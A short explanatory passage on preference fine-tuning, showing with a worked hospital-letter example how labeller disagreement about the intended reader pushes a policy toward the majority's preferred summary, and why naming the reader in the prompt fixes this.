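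When labellers disagree because of a criterion or reader that the developer can name, it is simpler to state that criterion or reader in the prompt. Suppose 55% of labellers imagine the patient reading the summary of a hospital letter and 45% imagine the family doctor, and each picks the right summary for that reader 95% of the time. If the prompt doesn't name the reader, the patient's version gets 54.5% of the votes. With a β of 0.05, a policy that started out equally likely to write either version would then write the patient's version 97% of the time, even for doctors. If the prompt does name the reader, 95% of the same labellers pick the patient's version for patients and 95% pick the doctor's version for doctors, so the policy learns to write a different summary for each.

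This requires labellers to know who the reader is when they judge a response, and the model to have the same information when it writes one. It won't settle a dispute between two doctors who want different amounts of detail unless they tell the model what they prefer.
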